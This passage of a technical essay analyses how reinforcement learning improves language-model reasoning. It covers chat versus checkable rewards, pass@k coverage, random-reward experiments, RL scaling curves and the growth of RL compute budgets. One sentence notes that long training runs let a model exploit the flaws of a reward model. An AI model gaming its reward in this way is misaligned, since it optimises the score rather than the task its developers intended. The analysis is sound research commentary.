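|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
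| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics with the rule, half chat with the reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat requests, which have no correct answers, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with a strict rule for checking answers. Training with the rule was better only on the hardest problems, those from AIME, and it left the model far behind the chat-trained one in open-ended conversation. Adding more checkable questions doesn't seem to help with conversation. General-Reasoner, an earlier model built on the same base and trained on 46 times as many of them, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics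 problems.

Better formatting explains little of the improvement in mathematics. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors on MATH-500 and found that the base model got only 1.8% of the questions wrong because of badly formatted answers. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, whichever reward they used.

The results for conversation call for more caution because another language model judged the answers, and its preferences may resemble those of the reward model. The models trained on chat also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to favor. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 77.0% compared with 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics with the rule.

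Hu and colleagues' experiment had the same asymmetry, since training on less structured subjects helped with mathematics and code but not the reverse. One explanation is that pretraining had already taught these models a lot of mathematics and programming, and almost any reinforcement learning makes them use it better. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) takes a similar view, based on models trained on 92,000 examples from six fields. It concludes that reinforcement learning can draw out knowledge from pretraining in mathematics, code and science, but is more likely to build new reasoning skills in fields that pretraining covers poorly. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement on checkable tasks, whereas conversation kept improving with more.

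Checkable rewards may still be necessary for a model such as o1 or R1. Yin and colleagues' runs had only about 61,000 rollouts each and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer, while R1-Zero's run had 5.3 million rollouts and far longer answers. No version of their model scored above 15% on AIME, so the experiment covers only the first and easiest part of the gain. Ease of checking probably matters more in longer runs, because they give a model much more opportunity to exploit the flaws of a reward model. DeepSeek avoided neural judges for reasoning tasks for this reason.

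Large developers have also been trying to extend the method to tasks that are hard to verify. In August 2025, Epoch AI cited OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which involved general techniques for improving models on such tasks. Epoch AI expected the benefits to spread to more tasks but to remain larger on those that are easy to check. DeepSeek had already used reward models for general requests in the last stage of R1's training.

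Scores of newer commercial models don't show whether the gap has narrowed since. Hu and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro's 100% on AIME 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro's 93.2% on GPQA Diamond among the achievements of reinforcement learning, but those scores also reflect each model's pretraining and fine-tuning. As models approach the maximum score on mathematics tests, the gap in points between mathematics and writing will shrink even if reinforcement learning still helps mathematics far more. Measuring the real gap would require harder mathematics problems and a comparison of the same base model with and without reinforcement learning, as in the experiments on Qwen and Gemma.

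## Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or makes existing ability reliable

A comparison of a base model with its RL-trained version also depends on how many attempts each model gets. Nearly all the compute-equivalent gains so far are calculated from single attempts (pass@1). Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Training could raise pass@1 by teaching a model to solve problems it never solved before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, pass@k hardly changes at large k, and the compute-equivalent gain calculated from it is close to 1.

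Suppose a test has three problems, which a model solves with these probabilities on each attempt:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60% | 10% | 2% | 24% | 70% | 91% |
| After RL | 98% | 70% | 0% | 56% | 67% | 67% |

A model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in k attempts, so a 2% chance becomes 28% over 16 attempts and 73% over 64. At the slope of 1.2 used earlier, the CEG is about 15 when measured on single attempts, 0.8 on 16 attempts and 0.05 on 64. A proper calculation would need a separate slope for each k, since extra pretraining doesn't raise pass@64 at the same rate as pass@1. The trained model is far better for someone who asks once, even though it can no longer solve the hard problem.

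### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions. The six mathematics tests ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models already had some fine-tuning.

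The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 difficult competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The last two columns convert their scores at a slope of 1.2:

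| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | CEG from one attempt | CEG from 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | – | – |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 8 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 11 | 0.6 |

Pass@1 improved mostly in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell mostly after that. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, and this repetition may have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

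The early loss is too small to mean much. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same test, three of them matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. On MATH-500, all six slightly exceeded it. "Roughly unchanged" describes these runs better than the paper's claim that base models consistently score higher when allowed many attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. They argue that the model learns only from text it generates, and nearly anything it writes outside its usual patterns is nonsense that earns no reward. Distillation doesn't have this limit because the examples come from another model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k they tried.

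### Lucky guesses and unsound reasoning

Guessing becomes a serious problem for pass@k at large k. On AIME, five random guesses would almost never include the right answer, but 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. A base model that writes varied, careless solutions could benefit more from this than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's correct answers came from luck rather than sound reasoning. They removed the AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the base model still caught up with the trained model. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems (they set aside a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model had at least one for four of six. Programming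 is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and the base models caught up there too.

But one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for one that should be 905. The errors cancel, so it still gets the correct answer, 73. Its final equation is sound, so whether the solution counts as correct depends on how strict the reader is.

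Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt with both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was much less apparent on MATH-500 and another competition test, because the base model could already solve both properly within a few attempts. Minerva showed no improvement.

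There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the judge. They had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts themselves. The judge may still favour solutions that resemble R1's style, which would help the trained model.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the final answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and let α and β be the chances of a correct answer after sound and unsound reasoning. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

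sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −s(α − β) / σ

If s is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, these come to +1.46 and −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument applies only if some attempts are already sound. It therefore supports the view that training improves the quality of reasoning, but it doesn't show that training produces reasoning the base model could never have written.

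### Longer training and combined skills

The best-known evidence for new ability is *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, who trained for much longer than usual. Cheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that prolonged training can widen coverage, with larger gains generally where the base model's coverage was low. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after training but also acknowledged losses in pass@k. *ProRL* attributes the earlier negative results to experiments that used a single field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. Yue and colleagues' run lost coverage as it went on, so extra steps evidently don't help by themselves, and the variety of the problems probably matters as well.

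Artificial tasks give a clearer test because researchers can control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions by applying one to the result of the other. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reinforcement learning on single functions had this effect. The latter result fits *OMEGA* (2025), where models trained on separate mathematical skills did well on each skill but struggled to combine them.

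Yuan and colleagues argue that the "only reranking" finding holds just for tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. Two other studies of artificial tasks support them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their models generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to solution structures absent from training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* studied a model whose pretraining data was fully known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

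Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, are more sceptical that reinforcement learning adds new ability. They taught three versions of a small Qwen model to do arithmetic with relabelled numbers. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and a mixed version used either method at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then raised the mixed version to at least 95%, because it learned which method suited which problem. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%. Training improved the methods each version already had, but no new method appeared.

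These results are compatible if a new skill can consist of old steps in a new order. On long problems, a large enough gain in reliability amounts to a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete it 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the full solution.

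### Random and wrong rewards

If training mostly draws out what a model can already do, a poor reward might be enough. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained with an emphasis on mathematics, and changed only the rule for awarding points. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 beforehand. The last column again uses a slope of 1.2:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points | Compute-equivalent gain |
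|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 13 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 10 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 7 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 6 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 3 |

Training with rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about mathematics, produced a gain that would ordinarily suggest a sixfold increase in pretraining compute. The same rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

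Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to Qwen's tendency to include Python code in its answers, even though it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with the poor rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. Without any training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

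Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of the clip in GRPO's objective. On average, random advantages push a token's probability up as often as down, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning or Memorization?* how the clip can upset this balance. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at 85% probability has clipping limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can fall below 68%, where the clip leaves a net upward push, but it can never reach 102%. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the reliable improvement disappeared.

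Wu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly reinforces memory. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen reproduced none. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. With those rewards, Qwen surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the same model before this training, but Llama did not.

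Memory may not be the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a small improvement on LiveMathBench as well. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, and the paper suggests that it had learned to format its answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that two starting models changed by different amounts when trained on identical rollouts with random rewards. It argues that such training makes behaviour more usable if the model can already produce it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the competing studies used different training problems, answer lengths and learning rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considered the question still open as of October 2026. It reports that some researchers think the clipping effect is too weak to matter and have seen gains from random rewards in other model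 families.

A gain measured only on Qwen, and only on tests older than the model, is therefore weak evidence of what the correct rewards taught it. In the table above, correct rewards were worth only about twice as much compute as random ones (13 against 6). That ratio doesn't carry over to newer problems. On AIME 2025, which the model could not have seen, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for rewarding correct answers, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. R1's large lead over V3 on the same competition is also hard to explain by memory. Future measurements of the CEG would be more convincing if they included a random-reward run as a control.

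### When coverage grows and when it shrinks

How training can change pass@k at large k depends largely on the base model's starting success rate. If the model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so training can only leave pass@1024 unchanged or lower it. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has only a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024, and training that raises its success rate to 1% would raise that chance to nearly 100%. This fits the mixed pass@1024 results of Cheng and colleagues, who found losses mostly in mathematics and a gain on a puzzle that the base model rarely solved. It also fits the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where training brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

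Training will tend to look as if it adds no new ability when a model is tested on moderately hard problems, but can look as if it does when the same model is tested on very hard ones. The length of training also matters, because the model may never find rare correct solutions in a short run and can lose them in a long run on too few problems.

For someone who gets one answer, the single-attempt CEG is the right measure in either case. In the three-problem example, the base model would need 12 attempts at the medium problem to match the trained model's 70% chance of solving it, and the user would need a way to recognise the correct answer. A programmer with good unit tests can recognise it and could run the base model repeatedly instead, so the CEG at the number of attempts they can run is more relevant to them.

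## How the gain grows as reinforcement learning is scaled up

The gains estimated so far each describe a finished model, so they don't show how much larger the gain would have been with ten or a hundred times as much compute for reasoning RL. The main evidence on that comes from training curves, which plot a test score against the compute used up to that point in training.

### The o1 and o3 curves

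When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts plotting the model's pass@1 score on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute the model uses to think before answering. The score rises with compute in both charts, and the points lie close to a straight line.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but a later version labels them with relative compute, and each covers a factor of about 100. The launch video for o3 in April 2025 had a similar training chart for another version of the AIME test. That chart covers a factor of 1,000 for o1 and a further factor of 10 for o3, and the score rises from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both training compute and the amount of thinking by an order of magnitude.

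None of these charts gives compute in FLOP or as a share of pretraining, so they can't be used to calculate r. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the answers were at each point on the training curves. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, some of the rise on its training curve came from extra inference compute. The curves cover only competition mathematics, where reasoning RL helps most.

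### Ord's estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used the slopes of these charts to estimate how much reinforcement learning it would take to match a new generation of GPT. The argument has four steps:

1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raises o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds about the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, though some other models and tests level off earlier.
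2. Using 100 times as much RL compute raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the slope, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.
3. Two older estimates, from Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 Epoch AI analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, imply that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute.
4. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Matching such a jump would take 1,000 times the inference compute, or 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

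These steps imply a general conversion rate. By the second step, increasing RL compute by a factor of 10ⁿ is equivalent to increasing inference compute by a factor of 10^(n/2). By the third, every 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, so the same increase in RL compute is equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 10^(n/3).

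| Increase in RL compute | Equivalent increase in inference | Equivalent increase in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The last column also gives the factor by which the compute-equivalent gain grows. On Ord's figures, the gain rises with the cube root of RL compute, so doubling the gain takes eight times as much RL compute. That was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning took only a small share of the training budget.

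### Checking the exchange rate

The second step also holds when accuracy is measured in log-odds. Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 1.39 to the log-odds, while a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 0.69 on the o1 chart and 0.76 on the longer o3 chart. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 11,000 times as much RL compute at the o1 rate, or about 4,500 times as much at the o3 rate, so 10,000 is a reasonable round estimate for AIME.

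Ord also compares how many tokens different models need to reach the same score. o1 needs about three times as many as o3, which matches the exchange rate if o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1. This comparison avoids the problem of answers growing longer during training. But if OpenAI built o3 on a better base model, that accounts for some of the reduction in tokens, and the return on reinforcement learning was even lower. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but he infers that increase from the pattern, so this comparison doesn't confirm the exchange rate.

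The third step is the weakest, because both estimates predate reasoning models, which use inference compute very differently. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o avoids that step. GPT-4.5 probably used about ten times as much pretraining compute, and it scored 1.35 to 1.73 higher in log-odds on AIME 2024, depending on which of OpenAI's two scores for GPT-4o is right. By this measure, ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as 2.5 to 3.7 times as much pretraining, rather than 2.2 times. However, GPT-4.5 seems to have had too little training in mathematics, which makes pretraining look less useful and reinforcement learning look better.

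The earlier comparison of o1 and o3 on GPQA Diamond gives a similar rate, about 2.5, but only if OpenAI built both models on GPT-4o. Part of that rate may also come from o3 thinking for longer.

An exchange rate of two or three for each tenfold increase therefore seems reasonable, but Ord's figure of 1,000,000 is much less certain. Matching a GPT generation would take about 100,000 times as much reinforcement learning if the rate were 2.5 instead of 2.2, and a few thousand times as much if it were 3.7. The calculation also assumes that the straight-line trends continue, but o3's AIME score had already reached 88%. Any further gain of that size would have to be measured on harder tests, and Ord knows of no OpenAI training curves for other benchmarks.

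In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI objected that Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It added that such trends often depend on details that outsiders don't have. The missing numbers matter less than the objection suggests, because the labelled version of the o1 charts confirms the factor of 100.

Epoch AI also argued that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. In one experiment it cited, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiment used much less compute than OpenAI used for o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made considerable progress since then, largely through better and more varied tasks.

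If the slope were twice as steep, ten times as much reinforcement learning would be worth 10 times as much inference or 4.6 times as much pretraining, and Ord's 1,000,000-fold increase would shrink to 1,000-fold. But the o1-to-o3 comparison shows no sign of a steeper slope, and no developer has published a comparable curve for a later OpenAI model.

### How much information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from scaling up reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Specifying one token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but the model can already predict much of the text, so for most of pretraining each token gives it only about 3 new bits.

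A reward for success or failure carries at most 1 bit, and the model gets it only after a complete rollout. If a rollout has 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the difference is about 3 million times. Even 1 bit is possible only when the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of p, a reward carries on average

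−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which comes to 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%.

R1-Zero shows that the number of bits is a poor guide to the benefit. Its 5.3 million rollouts could provide at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or less than 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining had provided over 8 million times as much. Yet those rewards helped raise the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information is much more useful than other information. A model nearly always benefits from learning whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely from learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

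The information argument also doesn't explain why the RL curve has half the slope. If each token in reinforcement learning were always worth 30,000 times less, the curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis but stay just as steep. It becomes flatter only if the information per token falls as training continues. That is plausible, because rollouts grow longer and developers move on to longer tasks.

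Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the range of abilities a model gains from reinforcement learning more than its skill at any one task. The model can become extremely good at the tasks it practises, but it should gain fewer unplanned abilities than it did from pretraining. Consistent with this view, training on mathematics does not reliably improve performance in other subjects.

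### A curve with a ceiling

Reinforcement learning scores can be hard to predict at larger scales. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers outside language modeling had this problem because average rewards did not change smoothly with compute.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, after fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the model's average pass rate on those every 100 steps. The results fit a sigmoid:

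R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. These are the fitted values for four versions of it:

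| Version | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

On the standard curve, the model makes half of its eventual gain in 2,542 GPU-hours, 93% with four times that compute and 99% with ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing. A small trial can also favour the version with the lower ceiling. At 3,000 GPU-hours, the standard version has made 58% of its eventual gain and the version with longer answers only 8% of its own, but the version with longer answers has the higher ceiling.

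The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with the larger batch. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 and correctly predicted the rest. This was a fairly easy prediction, because the fitted curve rose only from 93% to 98% of the eventual gain in the second half, a difference of at most three points in the pass rate. The fit was still useful because it predicted that the score would level off, which it did near 65%. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same data. The sigmoid also worked for Llama 4 Scout, where data from the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score up to 45,000.

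Small technical choices can change the ceiling substantially. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and rounding errors make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This distorts the ratio q_i used in the update. When Khatri and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. At the slope of 1.2 used earlier, that gain is equivalent to about a doubling of pretraining compute, and no amount of extra reinforcement learning would have achieved it with the old settings.

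Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight changes, also raised the performance ceiling considerably. Other choices, such as how to normalise rewards, mostly affected how quickly the model approached that ceiling.

These improvements are not additive. When Khatri and colleagues undid one change at a time in the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed nearly the same, even without the precision fix. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 is therefore specific to the older recipe they started from, though the fix still helped on Llama 4 Scout.

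The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues used more compute by making more passes through the same problems, whereas a large developer can keep adding new problems. Their finding that a particular run will level off doesn't show that reinforcement learning as a whole is close to a limit.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Several studies and developers in 2026 have described RL scaling with a straight line on a logarithmic axis instead:

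R(C) = R_ref + b log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at some reference level of compute, C_ref, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* derives this log-linear law as an approximation to a short stretch of the sigmoid. If s is the share of the eventual gain that the model has already made, the sigmoid's slope at that point is

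b = 2.3 × B (A − R₀) s (1 − s)

The slope is greatest when the model has made half of its gain (s = 0.5), and it changes little around that point. By the time the model has made 90% of its gain, the slope has fallen to 36% of its maximum.

An invented example shows how similar the two laws can look at first. The sigmoid starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and uses B = 1 and C_mid = 10. The straight line passes through two points on the sigmoid.

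| RL compute | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 34% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 66% | 66% |
| 100 | 75% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 112% |

Between 3.2 and 32 units of compute, the two laws differ by at most a point. A developer with data only from that range could not tell whether another thirtyfold increase would add 13 points or bring the score to the top of the scale. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* had this problem because most of the runs stopped well before levelling off. Only the runs with a 20-million-parameter model provided enough data to estimate a ceiling.

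Cheng and colleagues fitted the two laws to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' held-out problems came from the same set as their training problems, which probably made their curves easier to predict.

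Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that both laws approximate the true curve over a limited range. A good fit during training is therefore no evidence for or against a ceiling. Their test covers only a doubling of compute, whereas Ord's estimates involve factors of thousands or more.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses another form, a power law in which the failure rate falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. The predicted score therefore approaches 100% as compute grows, with no lower ceiling. The paper finds that larger models learn more efficiently, but that the benefit of further increases in size diminishes.

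How the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) grows depends on the form of the law. If the score has a ceiling below 100%, the CEG on that test also has a limit, however much reinforcement learning the developer adds. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, the CEG keeps growing until the test is saturated.

### Curves from Meta and Xiaomi

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose linearly with the logarithm of RL training steps for the company's new reasoning model. Meta takes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning. The rise in pass@16 is weak evidence of broader ability because the model was trained on those problems, but accuracy also rose smoothly on problems outside the training set.

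Training steps are an awkward measure of compute because the compute each step uses depends on the length of the model's answers. Meta penalised long thinking during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. A trend that is straight when plotted against steps may therefore not be straight when plotted against FLOP.

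Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) plots scores on DeepSWE, a coding test, against the dollar cost of reinforcement learning for two models. The larger model, with 42 billion active parameters, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% at a cost of $2.6 million. The smaller one, with 15 billion, rose from 48.7% to 65.7% for $0.9 million, ending 7.3 points above the larger model's starting score. These figures don't give a gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, because each curve starts from none. Converting them into a CEG would also require knowing how DeepSWE scores rise with pretraining alone.

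Xiaomi has also tried to get more information from each rollout. Its rollouts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so a pass-or-fail reward would provide less than 0.00001 bits per token. Xiaomi instead uses a grader that compares solutions to the same problem, including those that pass all the tests, and gives more credit to the better and more concise ones. The grader accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's RL cost.

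## What happens when reinforcement learning is no longer a small cost

By Ord's figures, using ten times as much compute for reasoning RL improves performance only about as much as using 2.2 times as much for pretraining. Whether this is an efficient use of compute depends on r, the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute. It is very efficient if the extra RL adds a tenth to total training compute, but inefficient if it multiplies the total by five. The ratio has grown a great deal since o1.

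### From a few per cent to parity

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI could not tell whether the $0.1 million and $1 million figures described real models, but they are plausible, since R1-Zero's run cost about $0.2 million. Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, spending $1 million on reinforcement learning gives an r of about 0.03.

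OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 came next, within about four months. OpenAI disclosed the increase but not the level for either model. Ord uses 0.01 for o1 and 0.1 for o3 as an illustration, and no public information confirms or contradicts those values.

In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart comparing pretraining compute with RL compute. Ord reads it as suggesting that the two had become equal. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3, which was more than tenfold. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If the chart is accurate, half of that, or $250 million, went to RL, and xAI had reached Amodei's "hundreds of millions" within six months of his essay.

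DeepSeek scaled up RL more slowly. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, all of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the pretraining time. R1-Zero took 3.8%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the company's December 2025 model, gives an RL budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If "pretraining cost" means V3's original run, that is at least 266,000 GPU-hours, 1.8 times the total for R1. DeepSeek argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers used too little compute for post-training, and expects that a larger budget would improve reasoning further.

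The ratio is harder to define for DeepSeek's next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following, with its own reinforcement learning, then merging more than ten of these specialists into one model. A fair value of r has to include the RL compute for all of them, even though users never run them directly. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. Just to keep r at 0.1, DeepSeek would have needed three times V3.2's RL compute.

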